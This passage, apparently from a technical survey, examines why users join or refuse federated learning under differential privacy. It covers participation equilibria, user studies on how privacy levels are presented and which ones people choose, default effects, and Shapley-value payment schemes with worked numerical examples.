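Even a perfectly private option needs some reward, because the surplus is −k when ε = 0 and r = 0. Xiao (2012) made this point in *Is Privacy Compatible with Truthfulness?*, against the common view that people should be comfortable contributing their data because differential privacy puts them at little risk. Xiao argued that people don't give their details to a company whose products don't interest them, but they readily reveal private information to Facebook or Google in exchange for an email account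 or contact with friends.

Xiao also showed that people may not contribute honest data even when they benefit from the result. In one example, residents along a line report where they live so that a planner can put a facility at the median location. The planner also publishes a noisy count of residents at each point for others to use. In some cases, a resident who gives a false location loses almost nothing, because one report barely affects the median. This loss shrinks exponentially as the number of residents grows, while the privacy harm from an honest report stays roughly proportional to ε. A resident who cares about privacy is then better off lying. Xiao treats staying out as another way to withhold the truth, so people may choose not to join for the same reason.

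When a company gives its finished model to everyone, a phone owner who doesn't join gets nearly the same model, because one person's data improves it very little. The reward r in the formula is only the difference that joining makes, so even a very valuable model may give users almost no reason to contribute.

Users may also overestimate the privacy they keep by staying out, because their friends' data can still reveal things about them. *The Privacy Paradox and Optimal Bias-Variance Trade-offs in Data Acquisition* models this kind of leakage.

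Timing can discourage even users who would eventually benefit. They give up privacy and use bandwidth and computing power from the start of training, but the shared model takes time to become useful. Meghrazi (2026), in *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning*, found that participants can remain worse off for hundreds of rounds than if they had trained alone. Meghrazi also proved that if a rule limits how far any participant may ever fall behind, and that limit is small compared with the early losses, contributions drop to zero with high probability.

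Meghrazi instead proposes announcing a grace period, applying the guarantee only after it ends, and judging each participant's benefit by a personalised model. When participants' data differed slightly or moderately, they were at least as well off as if they had trained alone in nearly every round after the grace period, and overall performance did not fall. When the data differed severely, the guarantee reduced accuracy somewhat. A user who may leave after a few weeks would still have reason to decline.

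Finally, some people may be too sensitive about privacy to join for any realistic reward. In the two-option example, c never exceeds 3, so everyone would join if the strict option offered a reward of 3.5. If c has no upper limit, every finite reward leaves somebody out. Ghosh and Roth proved related limits on what a buyer of data can achieve when privacy costs are unbounded. *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals* (Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao, 2014) showed that these limits also apply to many other measures of privacy loss, including the version of differential privacy with δ. It also gave a method that avoids the limits in a special case, but the method is accurate only if not too many people have very high privacy costs.

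### When privacy depends on how many people join

So far, each user has been able to decide alone, because the server guaranteed a particular ε. Ghosh and Ligett (2013), in *Privacy and coordination*, studied a server that instead announces a fixed amount of noise that it will add to, say, the average of everyone's values. Each person's value has less influence on the average when more people join, so the same noise protects each of them better. If a single participant would get a guarantee of ε₁, n participants each get ε₁/n.

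Ghosh and Ligett chose this design because a server that promises a particular ε may be unable or unwilling to add enough noise if few people join. They also chose it because they thought a typical person couldn't name the privacy level they need but could say whether they would take part in a given study.

The decision rule above implies a limit for each user, the largest ε they would accept. A user joins if r − k − cε is at least zero, so the limit is (r − k)/c. Ghosh and Ligett leave out the fixed cost k and write the limit as v/c, where v is the value of the result to the user. They assume that only participants benefit from the result, so users can't get the same model without participating.

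Users know how privacy limits are distributed in the population, but not the limits of other individuals. They therefore estimate how many others will join and compare the guarantee they expect with their own limit. Ghosh and Ligett assume that a person's limit is unrelated to their data, an assumption they consider reasonable for some online behaviour but doubtful for medical records.

The best strategy always has the same form: join if your limit is at least some threshold t, and otherwise stay out. Let N be the size of the population and F(t) the probability that a person's limit is below t. If everyone follows this strategy, a participant can expect a guarantee of

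(ε₁/N) · (1 − F(t)^N) / (1 − F(t)).

The threshold is an equilibrium if this expected guarantee equals t. A user whose limit is exactly t then finds it just acceptable, users with higher limits prefer to join, and users with lower limits prefer to stay out. Everyone joining is also an equilibrium if even the strictest users would accept the guarantee under full participation.

More than one threshold can satisfy this condition. A simplified version for a very large population, which is not in Ghosh and Ligett's paper, makes this easier to see. Suppose limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let e be the guarantee that each person would get if the whole population joined (this e is unrelated to the one in e^ε). If only a share x joins, the guarantee weakens to e/x. Everyone with a limit of at least e/x joins, which is a share of 1 − e/x, so in equilibrium

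x = 1 − e/x.

At e = 0.16, the solutions are x = 0.8 and x = 0.2. If 80% of the population takes part, the guarantee is 0.2, which exactly 80% find acceptable, and if 20% takes part, it is 0.8, which exactly 20% find acceptable. Nobody joining is also an equilibrium, because the noise is too small to protect a few people in such a large population. The same users, given the same offer, could therefore produce a turnout of 80%, 20% or zero.

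The server might try to attract more people by adding noise, which means lowering e. At e = 0.09, the high equilibrium rises from 80% to 90%, but the low one falls from 20% to 10%. The low equilibrium falls because, with more noise, a smaller group is enough to provide any given level of privacy.

Ghosh and Ligett proved the general version of this result. The equilibrium with the most participants never gets worse when the server adds noise, but some of the others do. These are unstable, so a small disturbance moves people away from them. If e = 0.16 and users expect a turnout of 30%, the guarantee is 0.53, so 47% join. If users then expect 47%, 66% join, and turnout keeps climbing towards 80%. If they start by expecting 19%, only 16% join, and at the next step nobody does.

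The 20% equilibrium is therefore better understood as a tipping point than as a forecast. Its fall to 10% helps the server, because fewer people have to expect high turnout for turnout to become high. More noise lowers participation only if people stay exactly at the unstable equilibrium, which is unlikely if they can revise their choices.

Too little noise is a more practical danger. As e rises to 0.25, the high and low equilibria meet at 50% participation. Above 0.25, the only equilibrium is the one in which nobody contributes. If a server reduced the noise slightly to improve accuracy, participation could drop from about half the population to zero.

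Adding noise can make the result more accurate if it leads more people to join. Suppose the population has 10,000 people, half with a value of 0 and half with 1. At e = 0.16, 8,000 people join, and the typical error of the average is about 0.0027, mostly because 2,000 people are missing. At e = 0.09, 9,000 join, and the error falls to about 0.0023 even though there is more noise. This holds only if the people who stay out have the same kind of data as those who join.

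Reaching more people can also raise the share who join. Ghosh and Ligett showed that, for a fixed amount of noise, the best equilibrium approaches full participation as the population grows. If the noise is also large enough that someone would join alone, a sufficiently large population has only one equilibrium in which anyone joins, so users' expectations can't lead them to a worse one.

Users who join still risk getting less privacy than they require, because their privacy depends on how many others join, which they can't know in advance. In one of Ghosh and Ligett's examples, limits are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a lone participant would get ε = 0.2. The participant who came closest to staying out has about a 1.75% chance of getting less privacy than they require, even in a very large population. The server could remove this risk by showing how many people have joined so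 far, so that users could wait until the count was high enough for them. But if nobody would accept the privacy of a lone participant, nobody will join first.

A menu that guarantees a fixed ε for each option avoids this gamble, but users may still care about turnout. Cummings and colleagues point out that Ghosh and Ligett's users care only about their privacy, whereas patients who join a study of a rare disease also want the study to find a treatment. A larger turnout then gives others more reason to join, as in the small pools described earlier. Bassily and colleagues let each user choose both whether to join and how much noise to add.

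Adding participants doesn't always improve a federated learning model. *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* (2026) divides the model's error on new data into a part caused by limited data, which shrinks as more users join, and a part caused by differences between users' data, which grows. A hospital with unusual patients might therefore find a small group of similar hospitals more useful than a large mixed one, even though the large group would hide its contribution better under a fixed amount of noise.

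### How participation changes from round to round

In Ghosh and Ligett's model, users decide once, but federated learning runs for many rounds and users can leave between them. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) models this by giving each user a threshold that reflects their costs, device limits and privacy preferences. After each round, everyone sees x, the share of users who took part. A user joins the next round if the expected net gain at that level of participation is at least their threshold. Participation settles when the share who join the next round is again x.

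Whether it stays there depends on the slope of the rule, meaning how much next round's participation changes when this round's changes slightly. A small disturbance fades if the slope's absolute value is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the simplified game above, the slope is e/x². At e = 0.16, it is 0.25 at the 80% equilibrium and 4 at the 20% one. If participation dips from 80% to 79%, it recovers most of the loss in the next round, but if it dips from 20% to 19%, it then falls to 16%.

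Kim and colleagues use the term "domino exit" for participation that falls below a tipping point and then keeps falling to a much lower level. The risk depends on the distance between normal participation and the tipping point. At e = 0.24, participation in the simplified game settles at 60%, and the tipping point is 40%. If a news story about a data leak scared away just over a third of the participants, the remaining users would leave too, even if they didn't care about the story, because their own privacy had become weaker. At e = 0.16, participation would have to fall from 80% to below 20% to set off the same collapse.

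To prevent this, Kim and colleagues suggest watching for falling and volatile participation and switching automatically to safer rules before participation reaches the tipping point. In the simplified game, adding noise would work, since lowering e from 0.24 to 0.16 lowers the tipping point from 40% to 20%. They also prove that if the slope is below 1 everywhere, there is only one resting point and a domino exit can't happen. Their model assumes that all users expect the same net gain and differ only in their thresholds. They present it as a way to understand how participation can shift, and acknowledge that a server wouldn't know the gains or thresholds exactly.

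The same feedback could change the forecast for the two-option menu, where 50% of users joined because the rewards were fixed. Suppose the rewards come from the model and grow in proportion to participation, reaching 2 and 5 when half the population joins. The slope at 50% is then 4/3, so 50% is a tipping point. If participation slips to 45%, the strict option's reward falls to 1.8, only 43% join the next round, and participation keeps falling until nobody is left. If it rises to 55%, it keeps growing until everyone joins. A server that offers only a better model therefore has to convince users at the start that enough others will join, while one that offers fixed rewards can rely on the cutoffs alone.

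## Presenting the options to people and observing what they choose

The cutoffs that predict who joins are based on the assumption that users understand what each ε means for them and compare the options. Users of deployed systems rarely have to make this comparison. Gboard uses a single ε for each language model and lets users opt out. The US Census Bureau set a total ε of 19.61 for the 2020 data used to redraw voting districts, and residents could not pick another level. Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) note in *What Are the Chances?* that users usually decide only whether to share their data, and that many organisations disclose ε only in technical documents.

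A yes-or-no choice at one privacy level cannot show how the same people would choose among several levels. The evidence on that comes from surveys and experiments, and in most of them participants said what they would do in a hypothetical situation.

### Whether a promise of privacy brings people in

For *I need a better description* (2021), Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles asked 1,208 American online workers to imagine sharing their salary information with a pay-transparency initiative or their medical records with a research charity. Most also read one of six statements that differential privacy would protect the data, which the researchers had distilled from 76 published descriptions. None of the statements significantly raised willingness to share, but each group had only about 170 people, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect.

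The wordings did change what people expected. People who read that joining carried "almost no risk" had 2.6 times the odds of believing that hackers could not get their data. That belief is correct for local noise but wrong for typical central noise, where the server still holds the original data. None of the six wordings mentioned which kind of noise the system used, and neither did most of the published descriptions.

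A companion survey of 1,216 people helps explain why higher expectations did not lead to more sharing. About 60% wanted to know whether their data might reach other organisations, 52% asked about hackers, and 41% asked whether published charts could expose them. Among people worried about hackers, those who read that there was no such risk had three times the odds of sharing as those who read that the risk was higher than that of a break-in to their bank account. If 40% of the second group were willing to share, 66% of the first group would be. Reassurance about charts made no significant difference. Yet of these leaks, central noise by itself prevents only those through charts and other published results, so describing it accurately may not address what people care about.

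In *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked 598 American online workers which of 14 pieces of information they would give to a health app. Some read only about the benefits of sharing, while others also read a definition of differential privacy. The definition significantly increased sharing of the seven sensitive items, such as drug use and past surgery, but not sharing overall. The researchers repeated the description to anyone who failed a test question about it, and excluded those who failed again. The result therefore applies to people who had taken in the description, and may not hold for people who see a notice on their phone and are not tested on it.

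People shared more data under local noise when they were told its practical consequences instead of its definition. With definitions alone, participants agreed to let the app's server use 54% of the items under central noise and 50% under local noise, although local noise protects them better. When Xiong and colleagues instead explained that central noise requires trust in the company and local noise does not, participants agreed to share 53% under central noise and about 59% under local noise. Explaining the consequences also improved comprehension. In a further experiment with 540 people, only 19% of those who read the definition of central noise correctly answered a question about what an attacker could learn, compared with 87% of those who read about its consequences. Few people seem to notice that they have misunderstood, since only 13% of participants in another of the experiments rated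 the descriptions as hard to follow.

Participants in that experiment also gave their reasons. Of the 142 who refused to share sensitive data, 37% considered it too sensitive, 33% distrusted the technique and 19% distrusted the app or technology companies in general. A smaller ε would do little to persuade the last two groups, because their distrust doesn't depend on ε.

### Labelling an option

The most precise label is the value of ε itself. *We Need a Standard* (2025) reports that experts agreed a privacy label for differential privacy should include both ε and δ. One expert called ε "a Rosetta Stone" for comparing different kinds of differential privacy. But the number alone means little to most users, and the same ε can apply to a single message or to everything a person has typed.

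Odds express epsilon as a risk. Nanayakkara and colleagues asked 963 American adults to imagine that their employer was surveying the team about its manager. In this scenario, they wanted to answer "no" when asked whether the manager supported them, but feared retaliation. The manager knew that everyone else would answer "yes", and the manager would receive the number of "no" answers with Laplace noise added.

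The true count is 1 if the employee answers and 0 if not, so when the reported count is above 0.5, the manager's best guess is that the employee answered "no". The noise pushes the count to the wrong side of 0.5 with probability ½·e^(−ε/2). The label therefore gives two numbers, here out of 100 possible reports.

| ε | Reports suggesting a "no" if the employee stays silent | Reports suggesting a "no" if the employee answers |
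|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 |
| 2 | 18 | 82 |
| 4 | 7 | 93 |

People who saw these odds, as text alone or with an icon picture added, understood the risk better than people who saw examples of noisy reports. They were also more likely than people who read a description without ε to feel they had enough information. All three explanations of ε made people much more willing to share than that description did, and willingness fell as ε rose.

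This supports the assumption that a larger ε keeps some people out. It doesn't show that people can compare options, because each participant saw only one value of ε.

The odds also depend on the scenario. A manager who knows every other answer is a worst case, and few attackers know that much about the other users of a keyboard. For a federated model, the server could use a general limit. Leaving δ aside, someone who starts with a 50% belief that a user took part can end up at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) sure of it, which is 62% at ε = 0.5 and 98% at ε = 4. Such labels stop distinguishing the options when ε is large. Every option on Lange and colleagues' menu of 10, 20 and 30 would round to "100%", though this would at least show users that the formal guarantee is weak even for the strict option.

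Showing people the noise has worked less well. The example reports in the manager study contained fractions and negative counts, and people who saw them felt less well informed than people whose scenario had no privacy protection. In federated learning, the equivalent would be a long list of altered model parameters, which would mean even less to a user.

Plain names are the easiest to read. In *Conservative or Liberal?*, Jorgensen, Yu and Cormode (2015) thought it unreasonable to expect typical users to choose a meaningful number, and proposed that an expert attach values of ε to low, medium and high privacy. But a name only ranks an option against the others on the same menu. Xiong and colleagues expect most people to rely on experts to judge whether ε is appropriate, much as they do with privacy policies they never read. A menu could serve both groups by showing a plain name and the odds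 for each option, and listing ε, δ and the unit of protection in the details for experts to check.

### What people pick from several levels

In *Towards Understanding Differential Privacy*, Bullek, Garboski and colleagues (2017) studied randomised response, a form of local noise for yes-or-no questions. A person spins a virtual wheel and, depending on where it lands, either answers truthfully or gives the answer shown. Suppose half the wheel is marked "truth", a quarter "yes" and a quarter "no". Someone whose true answer is yes then reports "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no does so with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

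Participants first used three wheels with different amounts of noise, then chose one for a highly sensitive question. Xiong and colleagues report that 75% chose the most noise, 5% the middle level and 20% the least. People who chose the least noise tended to say they wanted to answer truthfully, which suggests they saw the noise as a kind of lying.

Visible noise can also worry people with nothing to hide. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) found in nine experiments that respondents were concerned that an innocent answer would look like an admission. Randomized response could therefore produce lower estimates of sensitive behaviour than direct questions did, although it is meant to encourage honesty.

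Some people also fail to add the noise correctly. In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Spinner-based Randomized-Response Differential Privacy Communication*, Ko, Viswanathan and colleagues (2023) found that many participants did not follow the wheel's instructions. Only 20 of the 60 participants used the wheel, so the exact rate is uncertain, but anyone who ignores the instructions loses the promised ε. Federated learning avoids both problems if software adds the noise, because users have no instructions to follow and a noisy model update doesn't look like a confession.

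A larger experiment found almost the opposite preference. In *Investigating User Perspectives on Differentially Private Text Privatization*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and colleagues (2025) showed 721 people from 41 countries short texts about health that they might send to ChatGPT or to a doctor's booking service. A five-position slider replaced the text with increasingly altered versions, and each person made ten choices.

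| Slider position | Share of 7,210 choices |
|---|---|
| Original text, no privacy | 59.1% |
| Weakest protection | 22.5% |
| Second weakest | 11.2% |
| Second strictest | 4.9% |
| Strictest | 2.3% |

These people cared about privacy. They averaged 6.2 out of 7 on a standard questionnaire about privacy concerns, higher than the samples in two earlier studies. They were put off mainly by the quality of the altered text. They accepted more privacy when a language model had rewritten the whole text fluently than when an algorithm had replaced single words or word fragments, often leaving nonsense. The method of alteration accounted for about 2% of the variation in choices, compared with about 0.3% for the sensitivity of the text.

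The instructions explained that the alteration would affect only the stored copy, not the quality of the reply. Participants would therefore have lost nothing by storing nonsense, but many still preferred readable text. A model based only on the reward and the privacy loss would not predict this.

The experiment also shows why ε alone is a poor label for such a slider. Meisenbacher and colleagues matched the slider positions across methods by how similar the altered text was to the original. The weakest protection then had ε = 3 for one method and ε = 1,400 for another.

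The two studies differ too much to settle how users would choose in federated learning. Bullek and colleagues' participants were hiding the answer to one sensitive question, while Meisenbacher and colleagues' participants saw their own sentences become incoherent. Users can't see the noise in a model update, so they wouldn't have the main reason that participants in the second study had for refusing it. Still, the contrast suggests that privacy sensitivity is not a fixed trait that a server could measure once and reuse for any menu of options.

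### What happens when people keep the default

In the slider experiment, everyone started at the original text, so anyone who didn't move the slider got no privacy. The 59% who ended at that setting include some people who preferred it and perhaps others who didn't bother to change it. People who worry about privacy don't always act to protect it. In Acquisti and Grossklags (2005), *Privacy and Rationality in Individual Decision Making*, 41% of respondents with high privacy concerns admitted that they rarely read privacy policies.

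A default could change the mix of users in the earlier example, which had a strict option (ε = 1) and a weak one (ε = 8). Suppose that 60% of users keep the option the server preselected, whatever their privacy sensitivity, and the other 40% choose as before.

| Preselected option | Weak | Strict | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, everyone chooses | 14% | 36% | 50% |
| Strict | 6% | 74% | 20% |
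| Weak | 66% | 14% | 20% |
| Staying out | 6% | 14% | 80% |

The strict and weak defaults both bring in 80% of the population, but the server gets very different data. With the strict default, only 6% of the population supplies updates with little noise, and all of them care little about privacy. With the weak default, 66% supply such updates, and most of them are a cross-section of the population. The server gains accuracy because many inattentive users give up more privacy than they would have chosen to. 30% of the population would have stayed out if they had thought about it, and another 21% would have taken the strict option.

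A weak default also makes it harder to learn what users want. In this example, users of the weak option have an average privacy sensitivity of 1.39, compared with 0.96 for users of the strict one. This is because the weak group includes many sensitive people who never made a choice, and the most sensitive people who did choose have left. An operator who concluded from the 66% that most users accept ε = 8 would be badly wrong.

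Published designs use different defaults for people who don't choose. Aldaghri and colleagues add noise unless a user declines it. Jorgensen and colleagues suggest ε = 1, the weakest privacy level in their experiments, for anyone who states no preference. If the default is not to take part, far fewer people join, but everyone who joins has chosen their level of privacy.

### Where simulations get their shares

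Lange and colleagues simulated a split of 54% strict, 37% moderate and 9% weak users. Jorgensen and colleagues had used the same split ten years earlier, citing the survey by Acquisti and Grossklags. That survey, from May 2004, had 119 respondents, whom the researchers recruited from people interested in taking part in economic studies at Carnegie Mellon University. Their average age was 24, and students were the largest group.

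In the survey, 53.7% had high general concern about privacy, 35.5% medium and 10.7% low. With so few respondents, the margin of error on the first figure would be about nine percentage points even if the respondents were a random sample of the population. The answers depended heavily on the type of data. While 40% had high concern about data on their offline identity, such as their name and address, only 0.9% did about a personal profile without identifying details. When Acquisti and Grossklags grouped people by their answers to several questions, only 26% had high concern about every type of data and 28% had low concern throughout.

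Stated concern also predicted behaviour poorly. Among people highly concerned about the collection of details such as their name and address, 87.5% had given their real details to get a supermarket loyalty card.

The survey had no question about ε, so each simulation used its own values. Jorgensen and colleagues assigned values between 0.01 and 0.2 to the 54%, while Lange and colleagues assigned them 1 for the easiest task and 10 for the others. Both sets of values are meant to represent the choices of the same privacy-conscious majority, but 10 is at least 50 times as large as any value Jorgensen and colleagues gave this group.

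The exact shares may matter less than this choice of values. In Lange and colleagues' results, moving from the 54/37/9 split to 34/43/23 raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points. The survey provides no evidence for their assumption that everyone joins. If half of the strict group, the people the strict option was meant to attract, stayed out, the remaining contributors would be 37% strict, 51% moderate and 12% weak.

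## Setting rewards when privacy costs are known

The earlier menu examples took the rewards as given. Setting them would be easiest if the server knew how much each user minds sharing, which is the case Kang and colleagues study. They ask what a fair payment for data would be at each privacy level, and how much a server would pay if it wanted to keep as much as possible while still being fair. They base their answer on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group produces together.

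### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953. It starts from the value that each possible group of members could produce on its own. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, gives the example of a parliament with 100 seats, where a law needs 51 votes. One party has 35 seats and five others have 13 each. A group of parties has a value of 1 if it can pass a law and 0 if it can't.

A party's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when the parties join a group one at a time, in random order. The large party turns a losing group into a winning one only if it arrives third or fourth. This happens in a third of all orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. The small parties share the other 2/3 equally and get 2/15 each.

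A member's Shapley value is the average of what they add over all possible orders of arrival. Write U(S) for the value of the data from a group S. With N users, the Shapley value of user i is

φᵢ = (1/N) · Σ [U(S and i) − U(S)] / C(N − 1, |S|).

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of users in the group, and C(N − 1, |S|) is the number of groups of that size among the other users.

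Shapley derived this formula from four conditions:

- the payments add up to the total value;
- two members who would add the same to every group get the same payment;
- a member who adds nothing to any group gets nothing;
- if two tasks are combined, each member's payment is the sum of their payments for the separate tasks.

No other rule satisfies all four. Serrano considers the last one more a mathematical convenience than a principle of fairness. But in 1985 H. P. Young derived the same formula without it, by requiring instead that a member's payment depend only on what that member adds.

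When researchers apply the rule to data, they usually measure a group's value by the quality of a model trained on its data. Kang and colleagues let the value also depend on the privacy level each user chose, so a user who shares less adds less and earns less. The formula does not include how much users mind sharing, so two users who add the same amount get the same payment even if one minds far more. Kang and colleagues want to measure the data's intrinsic worth because people may be willing to sell it for too little.

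### Dividing the value with and without the server

In Kang and colleagues' main example, two users each hold a value of −1/2 or 1/2, and the server estimates the population average. Before any data arrive, every possible average is equally likely. The expected squared error of the estimate is 1/12 with no data, 1/18 with one user's value and 1/24 with both. Kang and colleagues scale the reduction in error so that it equals 1 with two contributors, which makes it 2/3 with one.

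In this example, each user either sends their value without noise or sends nothing. The more private option is therefore to stay out, and users cannot contribute under strict privacy (a small ε).

Kang and colleagues offer two ways to divide the value. One counts the server as a member of the group, because the users' data is worth nothing without the server. If both users contribute, the server adds 0 when it arrives first, 2/3 when it arrives second and 1 when it arrives last. The server gets the average, 5/9, which leaves 2/9 for each user. If only one user contributes, the user and the server get 1/3 each.

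This division favours the server more as the number of users grows, because the server is indispensable while any one of many users adds very little. The server would get 74% of the value with ten users contributing to the same estimate, and 94% with 100.

The other division uses Shapley values only to split payments among the users, who together receive a share α of the value. The server keeps the rest. If both users contribute, each gets α/2, while a user who contributes alone gets 2α/3. This rule fixes the users' payments relative to each other, but the server can set α anywhere between 0 and 1. Kang and colleagues use it to study what a self-interested server would do.

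### The best α for two identical users

Here, c is the whole cost that a user feels from contributing. Elsewhere it is the cost per unit of ε, but this example has no ε to choose. Both users have the same c, and the server knows it.

A user has to consider what the other will do. If the other user sends nothing with probability p, contributing pays α/2 with probability 1 − p and 2α/3 with probability p. The expected payment is

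α · (1/2 + p/6),

and the user contributes if this is more than c. If α is above 2c, both users contribute, because even the lower payment of α/2 covers the cost. If α is below 3c/2, neither does, because even the higher payment is too small. In between, a user would want to contribute if the other didn't, but not if the other did. The equilibrium in which both behave alike is then random. Each sends nothing with probability p = 6c/α − 3, which makes the expected payment exactly equal to c, so neither gains by changing.

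The expected value of the data is 1 − 2p/3 − p²/3, and the server keeps a share 1 − α of it. A larger α brings in more data but leaves the server a smaller share. The best α is 2c for c up to 1/3, 6c/(3c + 2) for c between 1/3 and 2/3, and 0 for larger c.

| Cost c | Best α | Chance that each user contributes | Expected value | Server keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 100% | 1 | 0.80 |
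| 0.3 | 0.60 | 100% | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 50% | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 20% | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

At c = 0.3, the server pays each user 0.3 and keeps 0.4. If it set α = 0.5 to save money, each user would contribute only 40% of the time, and the server would keep 0.24. At c = 0.5, the server could get both users to contribute every time only by paying out the whole value. It keeps more with α = 6/7, or about 0.86, although each user then contributes only half the time.

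The payments are fair in that they treat identical users identically, but the expected payment equals the expected cost in every row of the table, so users are no better off than if the server didn't exist. At c = 0.1, each user gets 0.1, while the division that counts the server as a member would give each of them 0.22.

The server also earns less because both users are assumed to behave alike. At c = 0.5, it would do better if one user always contributed and the other never did. With α = 0.75, a lone contributor gets 0.5, which just covers the cost, and a second contributor would get only 0.375. The server then keeps a quarter of 2/3, or 0.17, twice as much as in the table. Random behaviour is wasteful because nobody contributes a quarter of the time, and both users contribute another quarter of the time, when the second contribution adds 1/3 at a cost of 0.5. Kang and colleagues' proof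 covers only equilibria in which identical users follow the same strategy, although their appendix lists the others.

A server that could choose the outcome would therefore leave one of two identical users unpaid. Joseph, Song and Chaudhury (2026), in *Fair Revenue Distribution in Data Markets*, describe the same problem in markets for datasets. When several sellers offer equally valuable data, a market that maximises revenue may pick one of them and pay the others nothing, even if it uses Shapley values to divide the revenue. They propose a guaranteed minimum payment for each seller. Finding the most profitable arrangement under this guarantee is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known, but they give an efficient approximation for when extra datasets bring diminishing returns.

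### When one user is more sensitive than the other

Kang and colleagues also simulated two users with different costs, who they suggest can be thought of as two groups. If both costs are below 1/3 and close together, the server pays enough to attract both users. If the costs are further apart, it may attract only the less sensitive user. If both costs are between 1/3 and 2/3, it always attracts only the less sensitive user, however small the difference. If both are above 2/3, it can't afford to attract either.

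Suppose the two users' privacy costs are 0.3 and 0.1. To attract only the less sensitive user, the server must set α to 0.15, because a lone contributor gets two thirds of α. The server then keeps 85% of 2/3, or 0.57. To attract both, it must raise α to 0.6, which leaves it with only 0.40. It therefore leaves out the more sensitive user, even though their data would add 1/3, which is more than their privacy cost of 0.3. If the higher cost were 0.2, the server would include both users, because it could attract them with α = 0.4 and keep 0.60.

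The fairness rule causes this exclusion. The two users' data is equally useful, so the server must pay them equally. If it pays the sensitive user the 0.3 they require, it must also pay the other user 0.3, three times what that user needs. A server that could pay each user their own cost would spend 0.4 in total, keep 0.6 and include both. Equal pay for equal data protects people from being paid less because they care less about privacy, but it also gives the server a reason to exclude those who care most. If their data also differs from other users' data, the model will be biased.

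Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, take the opposite approach, paying each contributor exactly what it cost them to supply their data. They prove that this rule gives contributors no reason to act strategically, and that no other rule based on contributions does the same. However, they study the cost of supplying samples, which a server can estimate more easily than someone's discomfort at sharing them.

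### The general result

The three ranges of c in the example are a case of a more general theorem. It covers any number of users who choose between two privacy levels, which may be a strict and a weak option. Choosing the weak option costs every user the same c, and choosing the strict one costs nothing. The theorem assumes that

- all users' data is equally useful and interchangeable;
- the server fixes one α for all outcomes;
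- weaker privacy always makes the data more valuable;
- each further switch from strict to weak adds less value than the one before.

The key quantity, γ(p), is how much a user's Shapley value rises if they switch from the strict to the weak option when each of the others chooses the strict option with probability p. Under the last assumption, γ grows with p, because data with weak protection is worth more when it is scarce. In the two-user example, γ(p) = 1/2 + p/6, which ranges from 1/2 to 2/3.

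A user switches if αγ(p) is greater than c. The theorem gives three ranges of c. When c is below a threshold, the server sets α to c divided by the smallest value of γ, which is just enough to make everyone choose the weak option. Above the threshold, the server pays less than that, and some users choose each option. When c is greater than the largest value of γ, the server pays nothing, because even paying out everything would not persuade anyone.

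In the theorem, the strict option has no cost, so nobody has a reason to refuse it. The theorem therefore can't predict who would stay out when users are offered a real menu. If the strict option had a cost, staying out would become a third choice, which the proof doesn't cover.

The theorem's result for the middle range also requires the strict data to be worth little to the server, a condition the theorem leaves out. Suppose that one user's data is worth 0.5 with strict protection and 0.7 with weak. Two users' data is worth 0.8 if both choose strict, 0.9 if they choose differently and 0.95 if both choose weak. These values satisfy all the assumptions. Switching to weak raises a user's Shapley value by at most 0.15, so at c = 0.1 the server would need an α of at least 2/3 to persuade either user to switch, and it would keep at most 0.32. If it pays nothing, it still gets the strict data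 and keeps 0.8. Yet the theorem puts c = 0.1 in the middle range, where the server pays. When a strict option already yields useful data, a self-interested server may have no reason to pay users to accept weaker protection.

Diminishing returns are a reasonable assumption for data without noise, but not always for differentially private data. Kang and colleagues also worked out their two-user example with a finite ε for contributors and Laplace noise added to the server's estimate. One contributor yields 2/(3 + 24/ε²) and two yield 1/(1 + 3/ε²). At ε = 1, that is 0.07 and 0.25, so the second contributor adds more than the first. This holds for every ε below about 3.5, because the noise is shared between two people instead of falling on one.

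There can then be two equilibria. Suppose that c = 0.05, α = 0.5 and ε = 1. A user receives 0.0625 for contributing if the other user also contributes, which is more than the privacy cost, but only 0.037 for contributing alone. It is therefore an equilibrium for both users to contribute and also for neither to, as in the game that Ghosh and Ligett studied. An α of 0.4 is enough to keep two contributors from leaving, and the server then keeps 0.15. To ensure that both start contributing, the server needs an α of about 0.68 and keeps only 0.08.

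### Ten users with three ways to share

Kang and colleagues' simulation of federated learning uses the three sharing levels described earlier: sending nothing, sending a result that reaches the server only as part of an average, and sending the result to the server directly. The server tries to estimate a characteristic of each user as accurately as possible, for example to choose advertisements. The value to the server rises with the logarithm of the accuracy, so each further improvement adds less value.

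They first calculated the Shapley values for ten users whose choices were fixed: five shared through the average, four shared directly and one sent nothing. When the users differed greatly, the privacy level mattered most. One user's data then reveals little about another, and the server can't use an average to target anyone, so those who shared directly earned more than an equal split and those in the average earned less. When the users were similar, the amount of data mattered most. Users who shared directly still earned more than those in the average with the same amount of data, and considerably more if they had 100 observations.

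They also made one user, such as a customer who spends far more, a hundred times as important to the server as the others. When users were dissimilar, that customer received most of the benefit if they shared a lot of data directly. When users were similar, it mattered little which one was important, and everyone with a large dataset earned more because their data also helped the server understand the important customer.

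In the second part of the simulation, users chose their own privacy level. Kang and colleagues assigned each user one of five patterns of privacy cost, searched for equilibria at each α, and picked the α that gave the server the highest payoff.

When users were similar, the server set α just high enough for the two users with the largest datasets, 100 observations each, to share through the average. The other eight sent nothing. A higher α would have brought in more users and persuaded many of them to share directly, but their data would have added too little to justify the payments. When users differed more, the server paid out a larger share of the value. Eight users shared directly, one shared through the average, and one, who had a high privacy cost, sent nothing.

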